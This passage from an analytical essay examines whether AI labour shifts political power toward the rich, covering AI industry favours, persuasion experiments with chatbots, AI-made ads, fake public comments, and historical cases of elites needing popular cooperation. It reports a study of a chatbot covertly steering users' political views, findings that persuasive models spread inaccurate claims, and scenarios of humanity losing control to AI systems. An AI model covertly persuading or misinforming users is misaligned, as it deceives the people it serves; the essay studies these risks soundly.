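| Immediate tax deduction for new equipment | Congress restored it in July 2025 | Any company that invests heavily |
| Defence contracts of up to $200 million each | The Pentagon awarded them in July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI |
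| Federal stake of about 10% in Intel | The government acquired it in August 2025 | Intel and the government |

The draft bill would have both helped and constrained the industry. It would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill came from a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, but House Democrats rejected it within hours.

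A presidential order can't repeal a state law by itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported on 29 November that the privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt since December 2025 to override state AI laws, and argues that no president or agency can erase them. Two years of effort on the industry's most prominent demand have produced an order and several proposals, but no act of Congress.

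The tax deduction is probably worth more than the four defence contracts. Together the contracts are worth at most $800 million, about 2% of the $41 billion that Campaign Legal Center says the US AI market generated in 2025. A company that buys $10 billion of chips can deduct the whole cost in the first year, which at a 21% tax rate postpones up to $2.1 billion in tax. Its later deductions are smaller, but it has the use of that money for several years.

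The same government is also investigating AI companies. In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models (Axios, October 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The investigation shows that the companies can't count on the government's protection, even if it leads to no penalty. The merger of AI companies and the state, which Carvalho explores only as a tail risk, would require much closer cooperation.

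Local opposition also limits what the federal government can give, because a faster federal permit doesn't help much if the county denies a local one. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed the construction of AI data centres in their area.

### Who pays for the favour

Suppose two rich companies are worth 50 each and everyone else owns 100. If the first company uses a friendly minister to take a contract, and its profit of 10, from the second, the first ends up with 60 and the second with 40. The first company's return on lobbying may be enormous, but the rich still own 100 in total, so b is zero for the rich as a group. If a tax cut instead moves 10 from everyone else to the two companies, the rich own 110 and everyone else owns 90.

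Many real favours do some of both. Exporters funded part of the 2004 tax holiday by losing their subsidy. A tariff exemption costs the Treasury revenue, but it also helps an importer take business from competitors who still pay the tariff. Donations to Democrats reduced the chance of an exemption, so Republican donors probably gained partly at the expense of other rich donors. Similarly, the defence contracts went to four companies that compete with one another.

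Adding up the gains of connected companies therefore exaggerates how much politics widens the gap between the rich and everyone else. General measures, such as the tax laws of 2017 and 2025, are better evidence of that effect because they benefit owners of capital whichever companies they own. Overriding state AI laws falls in between, because it would help AI developers as a group but harm both the people those laws protect and other businesses.

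Political favours that only move money among people who are already rich can still matter if they stop others from becoming rich later. A licence that protects an established company from a start-up takes nothing from the public today, but it removes a competitor that might have reduced the company's lead. This lowers d in the growth condition.

Officials who can choose among rich rivals can also charge for the choice. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences. The government also kept the power to close that market again.

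## Does AI labour make political money go further?

In the earlier worked example, the lead of the rich began to grow once a unit of money bought about seven times as much political work as before. AI labour has easily passed that mark for some kinds of work. A text conversation with a voter costs about five cents in computing, while ten minutes of a canvasser's time at $18 an hour costs $3, or 60 times as much. But to win votes, laws and rulings, campaigns also need voters' attention, legislators' trust or a legal right to act, and AI has made none of these cheaper to obtain.

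### What campaigns achieved before AI

Most attempts to change people's votes in US general elections have failed. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. It also reported nine new experiments, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold and again showed an average effect of zero.

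Some campaigns did better by finding out early which voters they could persuade. Working America, a political group linked to US trade unions, ran experiments well before election day and then focused on the kinds of voters who had responded. In one state this won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition, according to a summary by Kalla and Broockman.

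If a typical conversation with a voter doesn't change their vote, a campaign won't change votes just because it can afford ten times as many conversations. In that case, AI labour would make political money go further only if it made each conversation more persuasive or made it cheaper to find the few voters who might change their minds.

### What AI achieves in a paid conversation

Conversations with AI seem to be more persuasive than single messages from it, at least among people paid to take part in a study. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated how far they agreed with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes and rated it again. The most persuasive ordinary model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o,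 moved opinion by almost 12 points compared with a control group. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to move. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), models argued for one of the two leading candidates in real elections. Among 2,306 Americans in 2024, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The shifts were around 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

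The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, some of it wrong. In the British trials, telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Nature Asia (2025) reports that in the election experiments, accuracy differed between the two sides even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful.

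A more recent set of trials compared AI with skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics and offered prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' length and speed, its advantage disappeared against the same debaters, who had by then received extra coaching.

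Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. A campaign would therefore have to reach people shortly before they vote, or keep reaching them.

### The listener costs more than the speaker

People in these trials had agreed to take part and were paid for it, but a voter at home can close the chat window. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) measured what it costs to get someone to talk to a chatbot. The researchers spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to chat about politics, and 55 people wrote at least one message. Each conversation cost $3.68, including five cents of computing, so advertising made up almost 99% of the cost.

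If a canvasser had typed the replies at $3 a conversation, the total cost per conversation would have been about $6.63, so a dollar buys 1.8 times as many conversations with AI as with human labour, far short of seven times. Further falls in the price of AI would hardly matter, because even free AI would save only five cents a conversation.

Chen and his co-authors estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 for each person persuaded, compared with $100 for video advertisements. However, their assumptions favour chatbots. They assume that chatbots work as well in real life as in a survey, but that advertisements work only 1% as well as in a survey, which was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. With the experts' median of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per person persuaded. The estimates also concern opinions on policies such as college fees for immigrants, which are probably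 easier to change than a vote for president.

Chatbots are also hard to use on a large scale. When Chen and his co-authors advertised a $1 payment for chatting with one, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 wrote at least two messages. Showing the advertisement to half of all American adults would produce roughly 57,000 votes nationwide, on the same generous assumptions.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

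A company that runs a popular chatbot already has people's attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether such a company could use that attention to change political views. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters from three US states use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Some of the others used an unmodified chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

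The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Part of this gap comes from timing, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. If 40% of that effect lasted a month, as in the British trials, it would still be about 8 points.

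The effect was small partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to raise basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, although the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Even among users who did see a mention, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of the open conversation's. Users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their views moved no further. The mentions may have been too short to persuade, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

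Velez and colleagues kept their chatbot subtle. A company could instead train a model specifically to persuade, or steer its answers on many topics at once, but it would be more likely to be detected. The experiment is the best evidence so far on persuasion in ordinary use, and it suggests that studies that pay people to talk to a chatbot greatly overstate what its owner could achieve in secret.

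### AI-made advertisements

Advertisers can reach voters without getting them to agree to a conversation. Campaigns and other groups spent $187 million promoting AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms, according to a count reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). That was more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups.

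Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counts 164 AI-made or AI-enhanced advertisements identified by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them, or about $490,000 each. Almost all of that money would have gone on airtime and online placement however the advertisements were made. If filming one with actors would have cost $20,000, AI saved at most about 4% of the total. The saving matters far more to a council candidate who could never have afforded a film crew.

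These counts are also incomplete. The project finds advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and its own monitoring, and calls its total an undercount. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

AI also lets campaigns show scenes they could not have filmed at any price. A Texas advertisement showed the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico reading his old social media posts aloud. The posts were real, but the footage was fake, according to PolitiFact. Democrats largely avoided fabricated attack videos, betting that voters would dislike them, according to Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026). A campaign that saves money by fabricating footage can lose voters' trust.

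Cheaper advertisement production may even raise the price of airtime. If more campaigns can afford to make advertisements, more would compete for the same few weeks of voters' attention. Television stations and online platforms could then charge more, taking part of what the campaigns save on production.

### Bills and lobbying

Legislators had access to ready-made bills long before language models. In 2019, USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found that over eight years state legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from interest groups' drafts. More than 2,100 became law. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance that one member had written with ChatGPT without telling the others. A bill still needs a sponsor, time in committee and a majority, so a group that already has a good draft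 gains little from another.

AI could be more valuable for searching bills. A model can look through a thousand-page tax bill for a definition where changing three words would save a client money, but the client then has to persuade a legislator to make the change. A newspaper or small campaign group can run a similar search for such changes and publish what it finds without anyone's permission.

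Lobbyists supply labour as well as arguments. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by providing research, drafts and political intelligence that their offices don't have time to produce. AI makes this help cheaper to provide, but it also lets legislators' staff do more of the work themselves, such as analysing a chemical rule, so they need the industry's experts less.

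Companies in the industry would still know things that no public document contains, such as what the change would cost at each factory. Congressional staff would still have to decide whom to meet, and in the experiment on congressional offices those decisions favoured donors. Cheap AI labour therefore weakens the part of lobbying that depends on hours of work, but not the part that depends on access and private information.

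### Public comments

US federal agencies must usually let the public comment on a proposed rule and must answer significant points. Large numbers of comments can put political pressure on officials, even though agencies don't count them as votes.

Fake public comments were cheap to produce in bulk before AI. In 2021 the New York attorney general reported that broadband companies had funded a $4.2 million campaign that sent more than 8.5 million fake comments to the Federal Communications Commission in 2017, at about 50 cents each. The agency then repealed the rules the companies disliked, but its leaders had already proposed the repeal. Copied comments are easy to spot, but AI can word each one differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, sent 1,001 AI-written comments on an Idaho health programme to a federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments received, and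 people who tried to tell them from real ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them.

The closest thing to a documented case of AI-written comments swaying a regulator comes from Southern California. In June 2025 the region's air quality board voted 7–5 against rules meant to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules through CiviClick, an AI-powered advocacy platform. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, some said they had not written anything. The comments could have mattered in such a close vote, but gas companies, builders and some local officials also opposed the rules, so nobody can say whether the comments decided it.

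Agencies can respond by checking identities. Campaigns would then need real people again, and AI may help to recruit them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a short AI conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition under their own name. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the models that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. A campaign could therefore gain more by using AI to mobilise supporters than to argue with opponents, although these participants, too, were paid to chat.

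A single expert comment on a proposed regulation can achieve more than a thousand ordinary ones, because a court may strike down the rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. AI labour could replace some of the scarce specialists who dominate little-noticed hearings, but it could do so for both sides. Repeating an objection that one group has already made well also adds almost nothing.

### Lawsuits and research on opponents

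A lawsuit needs someone with the legal right to bring it, which in US federal courts means a person or organisation that has suffered a concrete harm. An organisation usually also needs a licensed lawyer to act for it. AI can draft the court papers, but judges have fined lawyers for filing AI-written papers that cited nonexistent cases.

Extra spending continues to have an effect after a court case opens, because the other side must answer each motion. A rich company could challenge every permit a rival needs across fifty counties at once. If both sides use AI, the result may simply be more work and longer waits, as Curl and his co-authors expect in civil cases.

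Research on opponents is different because the amount of material to find is limited. If a candidate's votes, speeches and business records come to 10 million words, and a model reads a million words for $5, the whole search costs $50. A campaign might run it several times to catch mistakes, but spending $50,000 would not uncover a thousand times as many scandals. A former business partner who has a damaging letter is still valuable, because no model can read the letter until that person hands it over.

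### A model in which opinion becomes cheap to move

Mass persuasion has so far been expensive because it requires people's attention. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) asks what rulers would do if it became cheap. In the paper, an elite needs majority support for a policy and can pay to change the share of the public that supports it. Small shifts are cheap, but the cost rises ever faster as the shift grows. The elite also doesn't know which policy it will want next year.

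Suppose that getting the right policy is worth 1 to the elite, and shifting support by a share x of the public costs 25x². Moving 20% of the public then costs 1, so the elite can buy a majority for any policy that already has at least 30% support. If AI reduced the cost to 3x², moving half the public would cost 0.75, and the elite could buy a majority for any policy.

An elite that is unsure which policy it will want later has a reason to keep the public divided. Suppose 65% of the public supports the current policy and there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite next year. Reversing the policy would cost 0.56, so the expected cost is 0.28. Spending 0.06 now to bring support down to 60% reduces the expected later cost to about 0.13, for a total of 0.19. Kunievsky calls this a "polarization pull". Cheaper persuasion makes the public move towards an even split faster.

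The result changes when there are two opposed elites. An evenly divided public is also easy for the next government to win over, so each elite may try to push support for its own policy too high for the other to reverse. At the original cost of persuasion, 70% support would be high enough, but at the lower cost the other elite could reverse even unanimous support. Kunievsky finds that better persuasion technology can either increase or reduce polarisation in this case.

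The model assumes that opinions stay where the elite puts them. In the British and American experiments, people's opinions mostly drifted back within months, so an elite would have to keep paying. The model also leaves out wealth, since both elites face the same costs and winning doesn't make the next campaign more affordable. It describes how cheap persuasion could keep rulers flexible, but offers little evidence about whether the rich would rule.

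### When opponents buy the same tools

If both sides rely only on money, making labour cheaper for everyone doesn't change their relative strength, as in the earlier worked example. But political tasks differ in how soon extra work stops helping and in what else the richer side can buy.

| Task | What stays scarce | What extra spending brings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuading voters | Attention | Little in general elections, more in primaries and ballot measures |
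| Advertisements | Airtime and trust | More airtime, with each showing adding less |
| Drafting bills | A sponsor and a majority | Almost nothing after one good draft |
| Lobbying | Access and private information | More meetings, if donations open doors |
| Public comments | New arguments and real names | Little after the main objections, unless officials respond to numbers |
| Lawsuits | A right to sue and judges' time | Continuing pressure on a poorer opponent |
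| Research on opponents | Damaging facts and willing witnesses | Little after a thorough search |

AI labour helps the poorer side catch up on tasks where extra work soon adds little. The retired teacher from the planning dispute can now have one good objection, one careful search of the developer's record and one competent draft, and the developer gains little from having a hundred of each. The developer keeps its advantage in airtime, access and litigation, where the work AI can do was never the main cost or where each move forces the other side to make an expensive reply.

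AI could also help poorer groups raise money. In the trial against professional canvassers, AI persuaded people to give Save the Children an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. If this worked outside a paid survey, groups with many supporters and few rich donors would gain most. The effect on a new donation was undetectable four and a half months later, so these groups would have to ask again.

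A richer side could still win if it had a more persuasive model. In the British trials, a tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added only 1.6 points to its effect, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because of their later training. Adapting arguments to each person added less than one point. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a scoring model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

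That training used 56,283 conversations with real people. Chen and his co-authors needed $2.39 for each conversation with an American from a paid survey panel. At that rate, 56,283 conversations would cost about $135,000, which a super PAC could easily afford but a neighbourhood group could not. If anyone published the result of the training, the neighbourhood group could use it and pay only for the computing.

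Equal access would still leave power with the suppliers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies behind the best models can decide which positions those models will argue for. A company can use this power without secretly persuading anyone, by refusing political work for one side or offering that side a weaker model. Customers on that side would then have to use whatever open model they could run themselves.

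## Do the powerful still need other people's cooperation?

AI labour could shift power even if nobody spent more on campaigns or lobbying. Rulers and owners have always needed workers, soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate.

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin, the elected government fled, and a right-wing official named Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Many senior civil servants ignored his orders, and the central bank would not give him money. A general strike stopped the trains and cut off water and electricity. Kapp gave up after four days because his soldiers could hold the capital but he could not run it without the cooperation of civil servants and workers. Each clerk and railway worker had a little power over him, however little they owned, because they could refuse to work.

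### Institutions that run without people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. One is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that both need human work to function. A government that wants tax revenue, skilled workers and a willing army has reason to build schools and keep people healthy, even if it doesn't care about them.

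If AI does the work, governments and companies lose a reason to seek people's cooperation. People also find it harder to steer them deliberately, because strikes achieve little and people without wages have less to spend. This can happen without anyone planning it, as companies replace staff to keep up with competitors and governments automate to keep up with other countries. The companies that gain can then lobby against laws that would protect human jobs.

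Kulveit and colleagues expect the same process to weaken people's influence over the state. A government that taxes AI profits depends less on its citizens' earnings. Automated security forces would not refuse an order out of sympathy with a crowd. If AI drafts and interprets the law, people may struggle to understand or use it. People could lose influence even while elections continued and they grew richer.

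The main risk the paper describes is that humanity as a whole loses control to AI systems. Carvalho applies similar reasoning to a rich elite whose AI obeys it. A feudal lord far outranked his peasants but needed them to grow his food, and he also needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith. If a family converted its car factory to make robots that farmed its land and ran its household, it would need neither workers nor customers. Since it would sell nothing, the government would have no sales, wages or profits to tax. Unlike Carvalho's "AI black hole", this could happen even if many companies sold equally good AI.

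*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people steadily lose power. If progress stalled while some essential jobs still needed people, those workers might gain influence, just as their wages rise in the models of partial automation.

The argument also assumes that people gained rights because they were needed. Being needed can't have been enough on its own, since slave owners needed other people's labour and took it by force.

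### Votes as a promise the rich could not break

Ruling elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to people who could then use it to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain this by the threat of revolution. Poor people could organise a revolt only now and then, perhaps in a slump or after a lost war. The elite could promise them money at such times, but everyone knew the payments might stop once the danger had passed. The vote let poor people set taxes themselves even after that.

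For example, suppose a poor family would get 10 a year under democracy and 6 a year after a revolution. If the family looks 20 years ahead, democracy is worth 200 to it and revolution 120. An elite that keeps power will pay the family 10 only in years when revolt is possible.

- If revolt is possible this year and in one later year out of ten, the family expects 10 now and 19 over the following 19 years. That is far less than 120, so only the vote prevents a revolution.
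- If revolt is possible in seven later years out of ten, the family expects 143 in total. It accepts the payments, and the elite keeps its power.

A better organised working class may get redistribution instead of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party and built a welfare state early, but became a full democracy only in 1919, when its army had collapsed and revolution threatened.

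British prime minister Earl Grey said his 1832 reform was meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". After riots in London's Hyde Park in 1866, Parliament expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. The Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales then fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901, and taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. But Acemoglu and Robinson attribute part of the fall in inequality to a growing number of skilled workers, and the tax figures span the First World War, so neither change isolates the effect of extending the vote.

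In this model, people get concessions because they can revolt, whether or not anyone needs their work. The effect of AI therefore depends heavily on whether it can replace the police and the army. If a government could put down any uprising without human help, the elite would have no reason to offer people money or the vote.

The model also assumes that the elite can't take votes back, because political parties form and excluding people becomes difficult. That isn't guaranteed in today's democracies. France introduced votes for all men after the revolution of 1848, took them away from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup a year later. Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000) drops the assumption. In its model, democracy redistributes income, which gives the rich a motive for a coup, especially in very unequal societies. AI could therefore strengthen that motive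 if it greatly increases inequality, and it could also reduce the number of people needed to carry out a coup.

### Riots, petitions and self-interest

The 1832 reform allows a direct test of whether fear mattered. In the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, farm labourers rioted across the English countryside between two general elections. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 of the riots and counted how many were within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies. Constituencies with more riots nearby swung more towards candidates who supported reform. The riots could account for about half of the national rise in those candidates' share of seats, and for all of it under some of the paper's methods.

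Places that rioted might have been turning towards reform anyway. To account for this, Aidt and Franck used travel time from Sevenoaks in Kent to help predict where riots happened, since the riots began near there and spread along the roads. They also found that the riots didn't predict the result of the earlier election. This is good evidence that the violence changed how people voted, although the rioters gained nothing directly. The reform raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, but still excluded farm labourers.

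Members of Parliament seem to have responded to other pressures. They had passed an early version of the bill by 302 votes to 301 in March 1831. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck found that urban violence had some influence on that vote, petitions and peaceful meetings had more, and rural riots had none. Members from counties that stood to gain seats were also more likely to vote yes. Because the bill passed by a single vote, any of these pressures could have decided the result.

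Investors don't seem to have expected a revolution either. Cox and Saiegh (2022), in *Suffrage Reform and Financial Volatility*, found that, after adjusting for events in other markets, British government bond prices moved no more than usual in those years. Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, argue that reformers mainly wanted to limit the power of the king. Property owners had long opposed professional police because the Crown might control them. Once taxpayers elected the people who set the budgets, they agreed to pay for police. In 81 towns that set up forces in 1836, policing took 23% of town spending the next year. On this account, giving richer taxpayers the vote made the state better at controlling everyone else.

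Evidence from other countries strengthens the case that the threat of revolution encourages democratic reform. *Workers of the World, Unite!* studied Europe between 1820 and 1938 and found that countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. For instance, revolutions in France and parts of Germany in 1848 preceded reforms in Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*.

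Changed moral beliefs and competition between parties probably mattered too. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that British women won the vote mostly because attitudes changed, since their campaign posed no serious threat of revolution. They doubt that changed attitudes explain why poor men got the vote, because Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe decades before Sweden and Germany acted on them. They also doubt that British Conservatives extended the vote in 1867 to win elections, since the party lost the next one and had given most of the new votes to towns where it was weak. But a party can misjudge its interests, so the defeat is weak evidence about its motives.

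If people won the vote because rulers feared revolt, automated policing threatens it. If parties extended the vote because they wanted new supporters, or because they came to think it was right, people could keep it even when nobody needed their work.

### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

Taxes are a better test of what happens when a government stops needing people, because the need for mass armies rose and then fell. Scheve and Stasavage, in *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, collected top tax rates for 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. Rates were low in the nineteenth century, rose steeply with the two world wars and later fell. Countries that raised mass armies for the First World War adopted top income tax rates above 70%, and some went above 90% during the Second, according to Stanford's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*.

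Scheve and Stasavage's *Democracy, War, and Wealth* compared inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000 and found little evidence that extending the vote raised them, but very strong evidence that mass mobilisation for war did. This counts against the idea that poor voters will tax the rich because they outnumber them.

Scheve and Stasavage think wartime governments taxed the rich heavily because it seemed fair, not because soldiers had bargaining power. Governments conscripted ordinary people to fight while owners of capital stayed at home and profited from wartime demand. Heavy taxes on the rich looked like fair compensation, even to many people who normally preferred a flat tax. Precision weapons and drones have since reduced the need for mass armies, so Scheve and Stasavage don't expect the same argument to return. A similar argument might work if governments gave AI companies public money and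 exemptions from the law, because voters could demand higher taxes in return.

In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) studied up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. Wealthy elites could therefore block a concession even when the state badly needed ordinary people.

After the wars, governments kept their larger budgets, and total revenue rose further, to an average of 43% of national income. But they stopped asking the rich for a special sacrifice, and top tax rates fell. The equalising forces (*d* in the growth condition) grew stronger while governments needed mass armies and weakened afterwards.

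### Governments that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their revenue from sources that most of their citizens do little to produce. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income and religion. He found some support for three explanations: oil money lets a government tax less and spend more, pay for stronger security forces, and grow rich without the educated industrial workforce that often demands a say in government.

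Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They compared each country with its own past, using records going back as far as 1800. Countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and many of the tests showed them becoming slightly more democratic.

The two methods can give different results for the same country. Suppose a kingdom was undemocratic before it found oil and is still undemocratic fifty years later, while its neighbours without oil have become democracies. Under Ross's method, this gap counts as evidence that oil hinders democracy, although the kingdom may differ from its neighbours in other ways. Comparing the kingdom with its own past shows no change, although it might have become a democracy without oil. Haber and Menaldo tried to account for that possibility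 by also comparing each country with others in its region that had few resources.

Who received the money may explain more of the disagreement. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the industry. In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's analysis and found that oil did hold back democracy from about 1980 onwards. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on how much of the money reaches the government. AI profits that stay with private companies wouldn't free a government from relying on its citizens in the same way, though they might make it dependent on the companies.

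Thad Dunning argues in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil revenue can even make democracy easier where private wealth is very unequal, because the government can pay for schools and pensions without taxing the rich, who then have less reason to oppose democracy. AI revenue is less likely to have this effect if the rich own the AI.

Oil is also a milder test than full automation would be, because an oil-rich ruler still needs clerks, police and engineers. Venezuelan oil workers joined a strike against President Hugo Chávez in December 2002, and production collapsed. Chávez dismissed about 18,000 of them, restored much of the output within months and stayed in power. Although the country depended on oil, the industry needed few enough workers that the government could replace them.

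### What came first in Norway

Norway adopted its constitution in 1814. Parliament won control over the government in 1884, and all men could vote from 1898 and women on equal terms from 1913. By the time oil companies found the first large field in 1969, Norway had strong parties and unions, independent courts and a civil service used to collecting taxes.

This order of events supports the view that strong institutions can survive a government's new wealth. It doesn't rule out the other explanation from Hadshar's comparison, that Norway's government depends less on oil than others do. But Norway's institutions are partly responsible for that lower dependence. Parliament chose to keep taxing both wages and spending, and in 1990 it created a fund to save oil revenue. Since 2001, governments have aimed to spend only about the fund's expected return.

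Norway still needs its workers, however, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a government needs almost nobody. Its institutions also had decades to prepare for an oil fund of today's size. A country whose tax base moved from wages to AI profits within ten years would have much less time.

### Which cooperation AI could replace

AI won't replace all kinds of cooperation at once. It is best at tasks with checkable answers, so it is likely to replace paperwork long before physical work or decisions that the law reserves for officials.

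| Who cooperates | How they can refuse | What AI could take over soon | What still needs people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officials | Delay, leak, resign | Sorting claims, checking returns, drafting | Decisions that require an official by law |
| Workers | Strike | Much office work | Repairs, building, care |
| Taxpayers | Evade, protest | Little while wages remain most of income | Earning the wages and spending that governments tax |
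| Police and soldiers | Disobey, stand aside | Surveillance and analysis | Most work on the ground, and command |

Taxpayers may remain important longer than other groups. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes brought in about 84% of US federal revenue in 2024. Some of that was tax on investment income, but a government that lost most of its revenue from taxing wages would be in serious trouble until it found a way to tax AI profits.

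Refusing to cooperate can fail long before machines can replace everyone. In 1981 almost 13,000 US air traffic controllers went on strike, and President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and non-striking controllers kept many flights going. An employer with AI that could do half the work might similarly outlast a strike that would once have succeeded.

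An illegal order is also easier to keep secret when fewer people carry it out. Suppose each official involved has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. Exposure is almost certain with 1,000 officials, but the chance falls to about 18% with 20. AI systems could restore some of this protection if they kept records that courts could inspect, or refused orders that lacked legal authority, but whoever controlled the systems might be able to remove those safeguards.

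Surveillance can discourage people from organising even while the police are still human. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues showing that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the technology helped suppress later protests.

### What might outlast the need

The Intelligence Curse gives three reasons why states came to care more about ordinary people: moral ideas from the Enlightenment, growing wealth, and the advantages a free and educated population gives a state. AI would mainly remove the last reason. It would make generosity more affordable, and its effect on moral beliefs is hard to predict.

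Pensioners show that people can keep political influence after they stop working. They can't strike and rarely serve in an army, yet the United States spends about a fifth of its federal budget on Social Security, which mostly pays pensions. Politicians protect it largely because older people vote. But pensioners also have allies among workers, who have retired parents and mostly expect to retire one day, and a whole population without work would not have that support.

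Granting people rights can also lead them to defend those rights. Aidt and Leon-Ablan found in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?* that places that gained seats in Parliament in 1832 sent more petitions afterwards, partly because local groups had become better organised. Parties that expect to win some elections and lose others also have a reason to keep holding elections, as long as no party thinks it can hold power permanently.

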